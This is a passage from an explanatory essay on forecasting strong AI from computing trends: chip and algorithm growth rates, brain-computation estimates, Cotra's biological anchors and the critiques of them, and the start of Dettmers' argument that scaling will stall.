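Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size. AI developers have mostly used more processors to train larger networks on more data, which adds far more parallel work than sequential work.

Memory could still have ended this growth. By Asterisk's figures, chips had become 90,000 times faster at arithmetic in twenty years, while the rate at which memory could supply data had grown only 30 times. The essay calculated that if memory were the bottleneck, training computation could grow no more than threefold by 2030, which might delay GPT-5 until 2040. OpenAI was able to release GPT-5 in August 2025 partly because chip makers stacked memory chips and gave them many more connections to the processor. Stacked memory ran hot and cost about 40 times as much per gigabyte, so the essay had expressed doubt about how far this option could go, but buyers paid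 the higher price.

### Graphics processors and smaller numbers

Ordinary processors multiply matrices inefficiently. They use roughly 20 to 40 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to fetch and control each instruction, but only about 1 picojoule to multiply two 16-bit numbers. In a graphics processor, or GPU, one instruction controls many arithmetic units, which divides the overhead among them. Manufacturers designed GPUs to calculate the colours of millions of pixels at once, a task that closely resembles the work of a neural network. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming tool that made GPUs practical for other calculations. In 2016 Google announced a chip made only for neural networks, and the following year Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single step.

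Brian argues that most of the progress in AI hardware came from reorganising chips in this way and had little to do with Moore's law. A rough check using figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, suggests that this is about half right. Epoch AI rates Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 at about 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016. The number of transistors rose from 15 billion to 208 billion, which accounts for a factor of about 14. The remaining factor of 14 came from using the transistors better and from slightly higher clock speeds. However, part of the increase in transistors came from joining two large pieces of silicon.

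Designers also made chips faster by using fewer bits per number. Scientific programs normally use 64 bits, and early neural networks on GPUs used 32. Nvidia's P100 could do fast arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, the H100 of 2022 on 8-bit numbers and the Blackwell chips of 2024 on 4-bit numbers. Halving the bits usually lets a chip do at least twice as many operations, because the circuits are smaller and the same wires carry twice as many numbers. A network can tolerate the rounding because each result adds up thousands of products, whose errors partly cancel, and because the chip can keep the running total at a higher precision.

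But precision can fall only so far. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings and gives a gain of eightfold or somewhat more. Only two more halvings would reach 1 bit, which allows just two values. Even 4-bit numbers, with 16 values, work mainly for running a finished model and are harder to use for training. Brian makes a similar point about hand-tuning the instructions that a chip executes. The first expert to replace automatically generated code can make it many times faster, leaving little for a second to improve.

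A fair measure of hardware progress has to hold numerical precision constant or correct for it. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* found that performance in 16-bit arithmetic rose 36 percent a year, with additional gains from smaller number formats and tensor cores.

### Computing power per dollar and per watt

The best recent series for computing power per dollar also comes from Epoch AI. Epoch divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Performance means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half the size counts as having the same performance. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent), which means it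 doubled about every 20 months. That is slower than the yearly doubling Moravec and Kurzweil had seen around 2000, but close to the popular figure of 18 months.

Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 percent a year, but a longer comparison supports the higher figure of 49 percent. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch but gives about 37 times the performance per dollar, which over nine years works out to the same 49 percent a year.

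These numbers use manufacturers' stated maximum speeds, and real programs run slower. They also depend on Nvidia's profit margins. Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its suppliers. If competition forced Nvidia to charge less, performance per dollar could jump without any technical progress.

Performance per watt has improved a little more slowly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that efficiency doubles about every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still used the 40 percent figure in 2026. Demand for computing has grown much faster, so the largest data centres need more and more electricity. Since mid-2024 the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months, which is growth of 2.3 times a year. Combined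 with the gain in efficiency, this implies that the computing capacity of the largest site grows about 3.2 times a year. That is close to the figure in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which reports a doubling every seven months, or growth of 3.3 times a year.

New AI chips have appeared more often while new manufacturing processes have taken longer. Nvidia released major designs in 2016, 2017, 2020, 2022 and 2024, about one every two years, and has since aimed to release a new product every year. The GB300 went on sale two quarters after the GB200 and offered about a third more performance per dollar. TSMC, which makes these chips, started volume production of its 7-nanometre process in 2018, 5-nanometre in 2020, 3-nanometre at the end of 2022 and 2-nanometre at the end of 2025, so the interval has grown from two years to three. The H100 and the GB200's Blackwell chips use closely related versions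 of the same process, so very little of the GB200's 76 percent gain in performance per dollar over the H100 can come from smaller transistors.

Even a count of operations that corrects for precision can understate improvement. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew by a factor of 2.6. The larger figure comes from an index that also includes memory and communication between chips.

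### Hardware, money and algorithms

Better chips explain only a small part of the growth in training compute, the total number of operations used to produce a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for the leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Multiplying 3.5 by the yearly factor of 1.49 from better chips gives 5.2, close to the reported 5. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and better chips for one quarter.

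More efficient algorithms are the third source of growth. A new method that reaches the same performance with a third of the computation has the same effect as tripling the number of chips. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by this gain in efficiency. In the extrapolation formula of the 1990s, better chips and bigger budgets raise C, the available speed, while better algorithms lower R, the required speed.

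Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, estimate growth of 1.5 times a year from hardware, 2.5 times from spending and 3 times from algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 to be conservative. The rounding has the same effect as lowering the algorithmic rate from 3 to about 2.7. A thousandfold gain in effective compute then takes:

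| Sources of growth | Growth per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.5 times | 17 |
| Hardware and spending | 3.75 times | 5.2 |
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 10 times | 3 |

A forecaster who extrapolated only the price of computing, as most did in the 1990s, would therefore expect a thousandfold gain in effective compute to take 17 years, but AI developers have recently been getting it in three. That gain doesn't necessarily make a model a thousand times more capable. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute or much more slowly.

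### How fast do algorithms improve?

The algorithmic rate is the least certain of the three. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three well-known estimates, under which the computation needed for a given result halves every 8, 6 or 7½ months. The estimates are similar but come from different kinds of evidence. The 8-month figure concerns the computation needed for training, the 6-month figure is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the 7½-month figure comes from the prices users pay.

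*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition between companies. To control for competition, the paper considers only open models, which anyone can download and offer as a service. It then divides by the fall in hardware prices, which leaves a factor of about 3 a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a factor of 3.2 for one test of graduate-level science questions, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

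For training, Tadepalli cites a study by Anson Ho and colleagues of 231 language models, which found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. The confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means that the computation needed fell by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives almost the same range, a factor of 2 to 6 a year.

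Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half of the computation. Together, all those they tested reduced it by less than a factor of 10, far below the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had found for the whole period.

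Much of the difference came from the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that nearly all language models now use. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grew with the size of the model. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The advantage is about 350 times when extrapolated to the training runs of 2023. Adding the other known improvements gives a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. The exact total is unreliable because it depends on a long extrapolation from experiments in which the largest transformer had only 29 million weights.

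The experiments also reveal a problem with using a single rate for algorithmic progress, because the rate depends on the model used as a baseline. If a developer trains the same kind of transformer with more computation every year, its efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to the previous year's transformer. Some of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress may therefore come from larger budgets rather than new algorithms.

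Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale and, according to Genewein and colleagues, finds a factor of about 6 a year. Its direct comparisons of pairs of models give factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly developers reduce the training compute needed to match a level of capability that some model has already reached. One of its analyses gives a factor of 60 a year and another gives 16, and its forecast for the next year is about 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can copy published methods and train on text written by stronger models, so this rate doesn't apply directly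 to the most capable models.

The table combines each estimate with growth of 3.75 times a year from hardware and spending:

| Source of the algorithmic rate | Gain per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, only improvements that help equally at any size | 1.09 times | 4.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all known improvements | 2.1 times | 3.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | 2.7 times | 3.0 |
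| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 2.9 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2.2 |
| MIRI, catching up | 20 times | 1.6 |

The estimates vary enormously, but the dates differ by little more than three years because spending and hardware alone would produce the thousandfold gain in about five years. The rate of algorithmic progress will matter much more if spending stops growing.

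### Which kinds of growth have to end?

Spending has the clearest limit. Epoch AI puts investment in AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. If it grew 2.5-fold each year, it would exceed world economic output, roughly $120 trillion, in a little over five years. Financing may become difficult long before that. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow, use savings or raise money from investors.

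Growth in spending on chips has already slowed. The quarterly sales in Epoch AI's price-performance data add up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, so spending tripled in the first year and grew by only 63 percent in the second. If it continued to grow at 63 percent a year, hardware and spending together would take nearly eight years, instead of five, to produce a thousandfold gain. The largest training runs can grow faster than total spending while the leading developers increase their share of the world's chips, since most AI chips probably don't belong to them or aren't used by them. That growth has a limit, because a developer's share can't exceed 100 percent. Longer training runs are another temporary source of growth, since runs already last for months and a company can't wait many years for a model.

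Electricity limits growth on a similar timescale. The largest AI data centres use close to a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes. If the record for a single site's power use kept doubling every 10 months, it would reach a thousand gigawatts in a little over eight years, roughly twice the average electricity consumption of the United States.

Hardware can probably keep improving at its slower rate for longer. At the current pace the Landauer limit is decades away, although the gains from lower-precision numbers will end much sooner. Growth of 1.5 times a year therefore depends on chip makers finding new improvements as the old ones run out, as they did after the warnings of the 1970s and 1990s.

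Algorithms can't improve forever either, because any task requires some minimum amount of computation. Nobody knows that minimum for human-level work, so the trend can't be used to predict when the gains will end. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if spending stopped growing while hardware and algorithms kept improving at their usual rates, the cost of running a given AI program would still fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. The estimate assumes that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on bigger budgets. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most past gains appeared only in large models, a slowdown in spending would also slow algorithmic progress, and growth in effective compute could fall towards the rate of hardware alone.

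## 2005–2023: machines reach the brain estimates and forecasters revise what is needed

Between 2002 and 2018, computers reached most of the speeds that the forecasters had estimated for the brain, mostly on schedule. The table compares each forecast with the first machine to meet it. Supercomputer speeds follow the TOP500 ranking, which is based on how fast machines solve a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Desktop speeds are manufacturers' stated maximums.

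| Forecast | Threshold | First machine to meet it | Year met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: a supercomputer by about 2010 | 10^13 ops | Earth Simulator, Japan | 2002 |
| Moravec, 1988: a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 | 10^13 ops | desktop computer with several graphics cards | about 2010 |
| Bostrom, 1998: a supercomputer in 2004–2008 | 10^14 ops | IBM Blue Gene/L | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 2000: IBM's Blue Gene in 2005 | 10^15 ops | IBM Roadrunner | 2008 |
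| Bostrom, 1998: a supercomputer in 2015–2024 | 10^17 ops | Summit, United States | 2018 |
| Moravec, 1998: a $1,000 computer in the 2020s | 10^14 ops | computer with an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card | 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 2001: a $1,000 computer in 2023 | 2 × 10^16 ops | none | missed |

Both of Bostrom's forecast ranges proved correct. He noted in October 2005 that Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 ops, and Summit passed 10^17 in June 2018. Summit also narrowly met his 2000 forecast that supercomputers would reach 10^17 ops before 2019.

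The date for Moravec's supercomputer is disputed. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, says supercomputers reached 10^13 ops in 2008, but Roadrunner passed 10^15 that year, and Moravec himself counted several machines above 10^13 by the early 2000s. In his oldest forecast, from 1974, Moravec thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million microprocessors and reach 10^12 ops in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. Nobody paid for it, and the first machine that fast appeared at the end of 1996.

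Whether a $1,000 computer reached 10^14 operations a second depends on what counts as an operation. The RTX 2080 Ti cost $999 in its cheapest version and could do about 10^14 calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, but only about 1.3 × 10^13 on 32-bit ones. Nvidia's RTX 4090 of 2022 came close to 10^14 in 32-bit arithmetic for $1,599, which is less than $900 in 1998 money. The rest of the computer would have roughly doubled the price of either. Moravec's forecast holds in all these cases because he had allowed until about 2030. Kurzweil's forecast was too high, since a thousand dollars' worth of RTX 4090 did about 2 × 10^14 16-bit calculations a second in 2023, a hundredth of what he had expected. He had assumed that the doubling time would stay at a year or keep shrinking, but it lengthened.

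None of these machines was a strong AI, and for most of the period no program came close. Moravec and Bostrom had forecast the hardware well, but its arrival was little help in predicting when the other requirements for strong AI would be met.

### Fast computers without strong AI

In the postscript that recorded Blue Gene/L, Bostrom added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. He still thought the lower estimate for the brain was sound, because a study of the early stages of hearing had also produced an estimate of 10^14 ops. In 2008 he explained that he had outlined "the case for" superhuman AI by 2033 without meaning to deny a case against it, and he put the probability below 50 percent.

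He had predicted that AI researchers' machines would lag the best supercomputers by up to ten years, and this lag was part of the delay. In August 2016, eleven years after Blue Gene/L, OpenAI received Nvidia's first DGX-1, a $129,000 computer that could do 1.7 × 10^14 16-bit calculations a second.

By then, the price of computing was no longer much of a barrier. The Foresight Institute, a group that promotes nanotechnology and other future technologies, published a post around 2009 whose author had predicted two years earlier that a brain-equivalent machine would cost $1,000 by about 2020. The prediction assumed that such a machine needed 30 trillion operations a second, a figure between Moravec's two estimates. Graphics cards had since cut the price of a couple of trillion operations a second to about $500, so the post concluded that a hobbyist could already afford a brain-equivalent machine.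 The Foresight Institute's *Early retirement* gave a higher price for a complete system with professional cards, at $2,500 per trillion operations a second, or $25,000 to $250,000 for the equivalent of a brain.

*Early retirement* also described two ways strong AI might arrive. If computing power was the limit, abilities would grow gradually as computers improved. If a key idea was missing, somebody might find it when the hardware to run it was already cheap and plentiful, and strong AI would then spread very quickly. People who study AI forecasts call such a surplus of computing power a hardware overhang. The post predicted that the software would arrive by 2029 at the latest.

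### Simulating brains

One way to use the new machines was to simulate nerve cells in bulk and hope that intelligence would emerge, or at least that something would be learned about it. Several groups built simulations as large as a mammal's brain, and one exceeded the human brain in number of neurons:

| Simulation | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
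| Eugene Izhikevich, 27 processors | 2005 | 10^11 | almost 10^15 | 50 days |
| IBM, Blue Gene/P | 2009 | 1.6 × 10^9 | 9 × 10^12 | about 11 minutes at one impulse per neuron |
| IBM, Sequoia | 2012 | 5.3 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 26 minutes |
| RIKEN and Jülich, K computer | 2013 | 1.7 × 10^9 | 10^13 | 40 minutes |

These simulations ran slower than the brain estimates suggest. Sequoia did about 1.6 × 10^16 floating-point operations a second and still ran about 1,500 times slower than real time. At the same efficiency, running in real time would take 2.5 × 10^19 operations a second, or 250 times Bostrom's upper estimate, even though the network had fewer synapses than a human brain. This is probably partly because the processors spent much of their time sending impulses to one another, which a count of arithmetic operations leaves out.

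A faster computer wouldn't have made the networks intelligent. Their builders didn't know how the neurons in any mammal's brain are connected, so they used statistical rules to assign the connections. The networks produced rhythms that resembled brain waves, but they had no memories or skills. When IBM announced in 2009 that its simulation had reached the scale of a cat's cortex, the neuroscientist Henry Markram protested publicly that its neurons were points, without the branches and membrane currents of real ones.

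Markram's Blue Brain project in Switzerland took the opposite approach and simulated a few neurons in great detail. It started in 2005 and aimed to model a column of 10,000 neurons from the cortex within two to three years. The model was supposed to run in real time on a computer doing 2.28 × 10^13 operations a second. Bostrom calculated that a whole brain at this level of detail would need about 2 × 10^19 operations a second. His figure seems to be ten times too low, because 2.28 × 10^9 operations a second per neuron for 10^11 neurons come to about 2 × 10^20. Bostrom saw the project as a way to get hard evidence of how much computing power is enough for human intelligence.

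The project never supplied that evidence. In 2015 it published a simulation of about a third of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue from a young rat, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Markram had said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which he helped to found, spent about €600 million between 2013 and 2023 and ended without simulating a human brain.

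The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. By the figures for the detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model, simulating these neurons takes about 360 million operations a second, which a good workstation could do in 1998. But in 2023 nobody had a simulation that reproduced everything the worm does. The map leaves out how strong most of the connections are and how they change with experience.

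### How much detail does a copy need?

Sandberg and Bostrom took up this question in their 2008 report *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. An emulation, in their sense, is a simulation accurate enough to behave as the original brain would. They didn't settle on one level of detail, and instead estimated the speed that each would require:

| What the computer keeps track of | Operations per second |
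|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Impulses of individual neurons | 10^18 |
| Electrical currents in each part of a neuron | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of chemicals in each part | 10^25 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 |

Most participants in an Oxford workshop favoured modelling the brain at a level of detail between individual impulses and chemical concentrations, a range that spans seven orders of magnitude in computing power. The requirement in the last row will probably never be met, since it is a thousand times Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of ordinary matter. In 2022, Frontier became the first supercomputer to pass 10^18 floating-point operations per second in the TOP500 test.

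These figures are much higher than those of the 1990s because they are for copying a particular person's brain, whereas Moravec wanted only a machine that could do the same jobs. A copy has to preserve whatever makes that brain work, including details whose purpose nobody understands. Moravec had argued that computing power can substitute for understanding, so a high requirement can reflect how little is known about the brain.

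Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, returned to Moravec's version of the question in 2020. His report compared four methods, including the old ones of scaling up from the retina and counting signals. The count used much lower firing rates than Bostrom's 100 impulses a second:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 impulse per second × 1 to 100 operations per impulse = 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second

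Carlsmith based his upper limit on energy. The Landauer limit prevents a brain that uses 20 watts from erasing more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, and he assumed that a floating-point operation corresponds to at least one erased bit. He concluded that 10^15 FLOPS would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 was below 10 percent. His count covers the same range as the estimates of 1988–1998. Two decades of neuroscience had improved the reasoning behind the estimates but had not narrowed the range much.

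He also said the computer would need the right software, which might be very hard to create. People had argued heatedly about this requirement nine years earlier.

### Allen's complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They accepted that computers might keep getting faster, but argued that strong AI also needs software, that writing it requires a scientific understanding of how people think, and that this understanding does not grow exponentially.

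They called the obstacle the complexity brake. The more closely scientists study a natural system such as the brain, they argued, the more special cases they find and the more specialised their theories have to become. Each discovery raises new questions, so progress slows as knowledge grows. They thought AI research had the same problem. Programs that played chess or answered quiz questions were brittle, and broadening one meant adding knowledge piece by piece. They expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near.

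Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. To show that software improves too, he cited a benchmark problem in production planning that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute, which was 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

He then argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves assumed. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, or about 50 million after compression, and he attributed roughly half of the compressed total to the brain. Those 25 million bytes are too few to specify 100 trillion connections one by one, so the genome must describe a few patterns that repeat many times, with learning filling in the rest.

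Kurzweil's argument limits how long the description of a newborn brain has to be, but even a short description can take a very long time to find. His example from production planning also had an exact definition of success, which strong AI lacks. Allen and Greaves, however, assumed that programmers must understand thinking before they can reproduce it. In the decade after their essay, developers trained large neural networks to write, translate and program without a theory of how people do these things, and often without knowing how the networks did them. The complexity brake may well hold for neuroscience, but it limited AI less than Allen and Greaves had supposed, because training replaced much of the understanding. This training required computing power that the forecasts of the 1990s had left out.

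### Could the computer of 1997 have run GPT-3?

The brain estimates give the speed needed to run a mind that already exists. Producing one takes additional computation, and a calculation using the fastest computer of 1997 shows how much.

That computer, ASCI Red, did about 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023. ASCI Red would have needed about 420,000 years to do that many operations.

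Running a trained model takes far less computation than training it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Language models produce text in word fragments called tokens, and for each token the computer uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition, a total of 3.5 × 10^11 operations. ASCI Red could in principle have produced about four tokens, or three words, a second, roughly the pace of speech.

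ASCI Red also had just enough memory. At 16 bits each, the model's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes. The machine had 594 gigabytes, split into about 4,500 units of 128 megabytes, so each unit would have had to hold about 77 megabytes of weights. At 32 bits per weight, the model would not have fitted. The processors had no 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, so the program would have had to convert each weight before using it.

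Generating each token also required reading all 350 gigabytes from memory. Each unit could read at most 533 megabytes a second, and the whole machine 2,400 gigabytes, enough for about seven tokens a second. In practice the units would also have had to exchange results after each of the model's 96 layers, and no program reaches a computer's maximum speed, so one token a second seems more realistic. At that speed, somebody with a copy of GPT-3's weights could still have held a slow conversation with a computer in 1997.

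McCarthy had claimed that old computers were fast enough for strong AI if only people knew how to program them. GPT-3 isn't strong AI, but it does things that nobody could get a computer to do in 1997, and he would have been right that computers were already fast enough to run it. But the missing program consisted of 175 billion numbers that no person could have worked out. Developers get such numbers by training, and training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, which would have taken 6,300 years on ASCI Red. The program was therefore missing largely because nobody had enough computing power to produce it.

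Ideas and data were missing as well. In 1997 nobody had invented the transformer, and the web held only a small fraction of the text that GPT-3 learned from. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on what had held them back: the labelled data sets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, and researchers had set the starting weights badly and used the wrong kind of response function in their artificial neurons. Fixing the last two problems took new ideas, but fairly small ones. The post points out that theory had even delayed the better response function, because researchers believed that a neuron's response had to be smooth. Faster computers let them try it and see that it worked.

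Later models needed less computing speed to run but no less computation to train. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, beats GPT-3 on most common tests with 8 billion weights. ASCI Red could in principle have run it at more than 90 tokens a second. But Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, more than twice as many as GPT-3's training. ASCI Red would have needed 15,000 years to perform them.

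Training also explains why matching the brain's speed was not enough. To train GPT-4 in three months, a computer has to sustain 2.5 × 10^18 operations a second, which is 25 times Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain and 25,000 times his lower one. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, it takes 7 years to increase 25-fold and 22 years to increase 25,000-fold.

### Cotra's anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, wrote the first detailed forecast based on the cost of training. She estimated when somebody could afford to train what she called transformative AI. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers by her colleague Holden Karnofsky, describes this as AI powerful enough to bring "a new, qualitatively different future". An AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does would qualify, though the term doesn't mean exactly the same as strong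 AI.

Nobody knew how much training such a system would take, so Cotra compared it with quantities from biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI counts six of them:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation that a brain does while growing up. At 10^15 operations a second for 32 years (10^9 seconds), that is 10^24 operations.
- The evolution anchor is the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10^41 operations. Nearly all of it comes from tiny worms called nematodes, because there are so many of them.
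- The genome anchor assumes a model that runs at the brain's speed but has only as many weights as the human genome has bytes.
- The three neural network anchors assume a model about as large as the brain and use measurements on existing networks to estimate how many examples it has to learn from.

The neural network anchors differ in their horizon length, which is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Predicting the next word takes about a second, while finding out whether a business plan worked may take a year. The cost is roughly

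training compute = operations per second × horizon length in seconds × number of examples

With 10^15 operations per second and 10^13 examples, training takes 3 × 10^29 operations for a horizon of half a minute, 3 × 10^32 for nine hours and 3 × 10^35 for a year. Cotra gave the three neural network anchors a combined weight of 65 percent, according to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. The lifetime anchor got only 5 percent. That low weight was wise, since Google's PaLM passed 10^24 operations in 2022 and GPT-4 reached 2 × 10^25, and neither model was transformative in her sense.

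She then projected when a company could afford each amount, given falling prices, rising budgets and better algorithms. From this, *Biological Anchors* estimates a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised the probability for 2036 from about 15 to 35 percent and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She now thought that an AI able to do most AI research would be enough, because it would speed up all later progress. Much of this research is programming, which a model can practise in short tasks, so she also expected a shorter horizon length. She had found, too, that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computing in 2020 as she had assumed.

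### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought the whole method was wrong, from Moravec's use of it in 1988 to Cotra's in 2020. He set out his reasons in an invented dialogue with the forecasters. In his view, the date of strong AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. The brain shows how much computing power evolution needed, with a design unlike any that engineers will use, and nothing in biology shows how much engineers will need in a given year.

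A brain runs on 20 watts, he argued, but nobody would predict strong AI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He thought they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their operations is therefore equally useless.

He also noted that Cotra's median was 30 years away, the same distance that Charles Platt had said AI forecasts always give. He criticized his own forecast too, since at nineteen he had called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level.

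The comparison with electricity goes too far. Developers have repeatedly found that language models improve in a fairly regular way with more training compute, but no one has found that they improve by using more power for the same calculation. The number of operations is therefore a better guide to a model's ability than its power consumption. But Yudkowsky was right that the evidence for this regularity came from experiments on neural networks, not from biology.

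He also objected to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a fixed result every two to three years. On that assumption, the methods of 2006 should have matched any AI of 2021 when given about 50 times as much computing power, which he found absurd. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly support him, because better algorithms did not reduce the computation needed by the same factor for models of every size.

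Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended a more modest use of the method, which was to estimate a rough latest date for transformative AI. If a crude and expensive route to it becomes affordable by some year, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one by then. A new invention can only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky replied that this works only if the expensive route leads to strong AI at all. He suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Later models went well beyond GPT-3, although developers also added new training methods, so the evidence so far favours Karnofsky on this point.

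### Checking the model against 2025

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were close to what happened, and that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared. The large error, it finds, was in Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed halved every 16 months, and had deliberately assumed slower progress than that. She had written that she spent less time on that forecast than on any other main part of her model.

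The retrospective uses a comparison by John Crox, who in 2025 checked a later version of the model against Epoch AI's data. In the model, effective compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, including a factor of 1.3 from algorithms. In Epoch AI's data, it grew by a factor of 10.7, including 3 from algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, the difference in algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the model's shortfall.

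The retrospective puts the gap between the models of 2020 and transformative AI at about twelve orders of magnitude, so the forecast date depends heavily on the growth rate. At 3.6 times a year, closing the gap takes about 22 years, until 2042, and at 10.7 times a year it takes 12 years, until 2032. Crox's full recalculation moved the date from 2043 to 2030. The choice of anchor mattered less than critics had feared, because the highest and lowest anchors largely cancelled each other out. Using only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same date as the weighted average.

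The retrospective treats the match between 2030 and current expectations in the field as evidence for the model. This evidence is weak because many people in the field follow the same trends in computing power, and transformative AI hasn't arrived to show whether they are right. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that forecasts based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, and warned that the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate its methods against. Forecasters can correct growth rates as data come in, as Crox did, but they can't correct the twelve orders of magnitude this way, and that figure still rests on Cotra's comparison with the brain.

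## 2025–2026: the current case that hardware or algorithms will stop AI short

Rapid growth in effective compute brings strong AI closer only if it continues. In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued that developers could keep scaling up their models for only another year or two. Dettmers had developed popular methods for running neural networks with fewer bits per number, and he says Nvidia's Blackwell chips use his findings about the best number formats.

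### From the cost of moving data to the end of scaling

The argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) runs roughly as follows:

1. A chip has to bring numbers together before it can combine them. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much cheaper but help less with moving data. A designer could easily add more arithmetic units, but the memory couldn't keep them supplied.
2. In any mature field, steady progress takes exponentially growing resources, because most new ideas only refine old ones.
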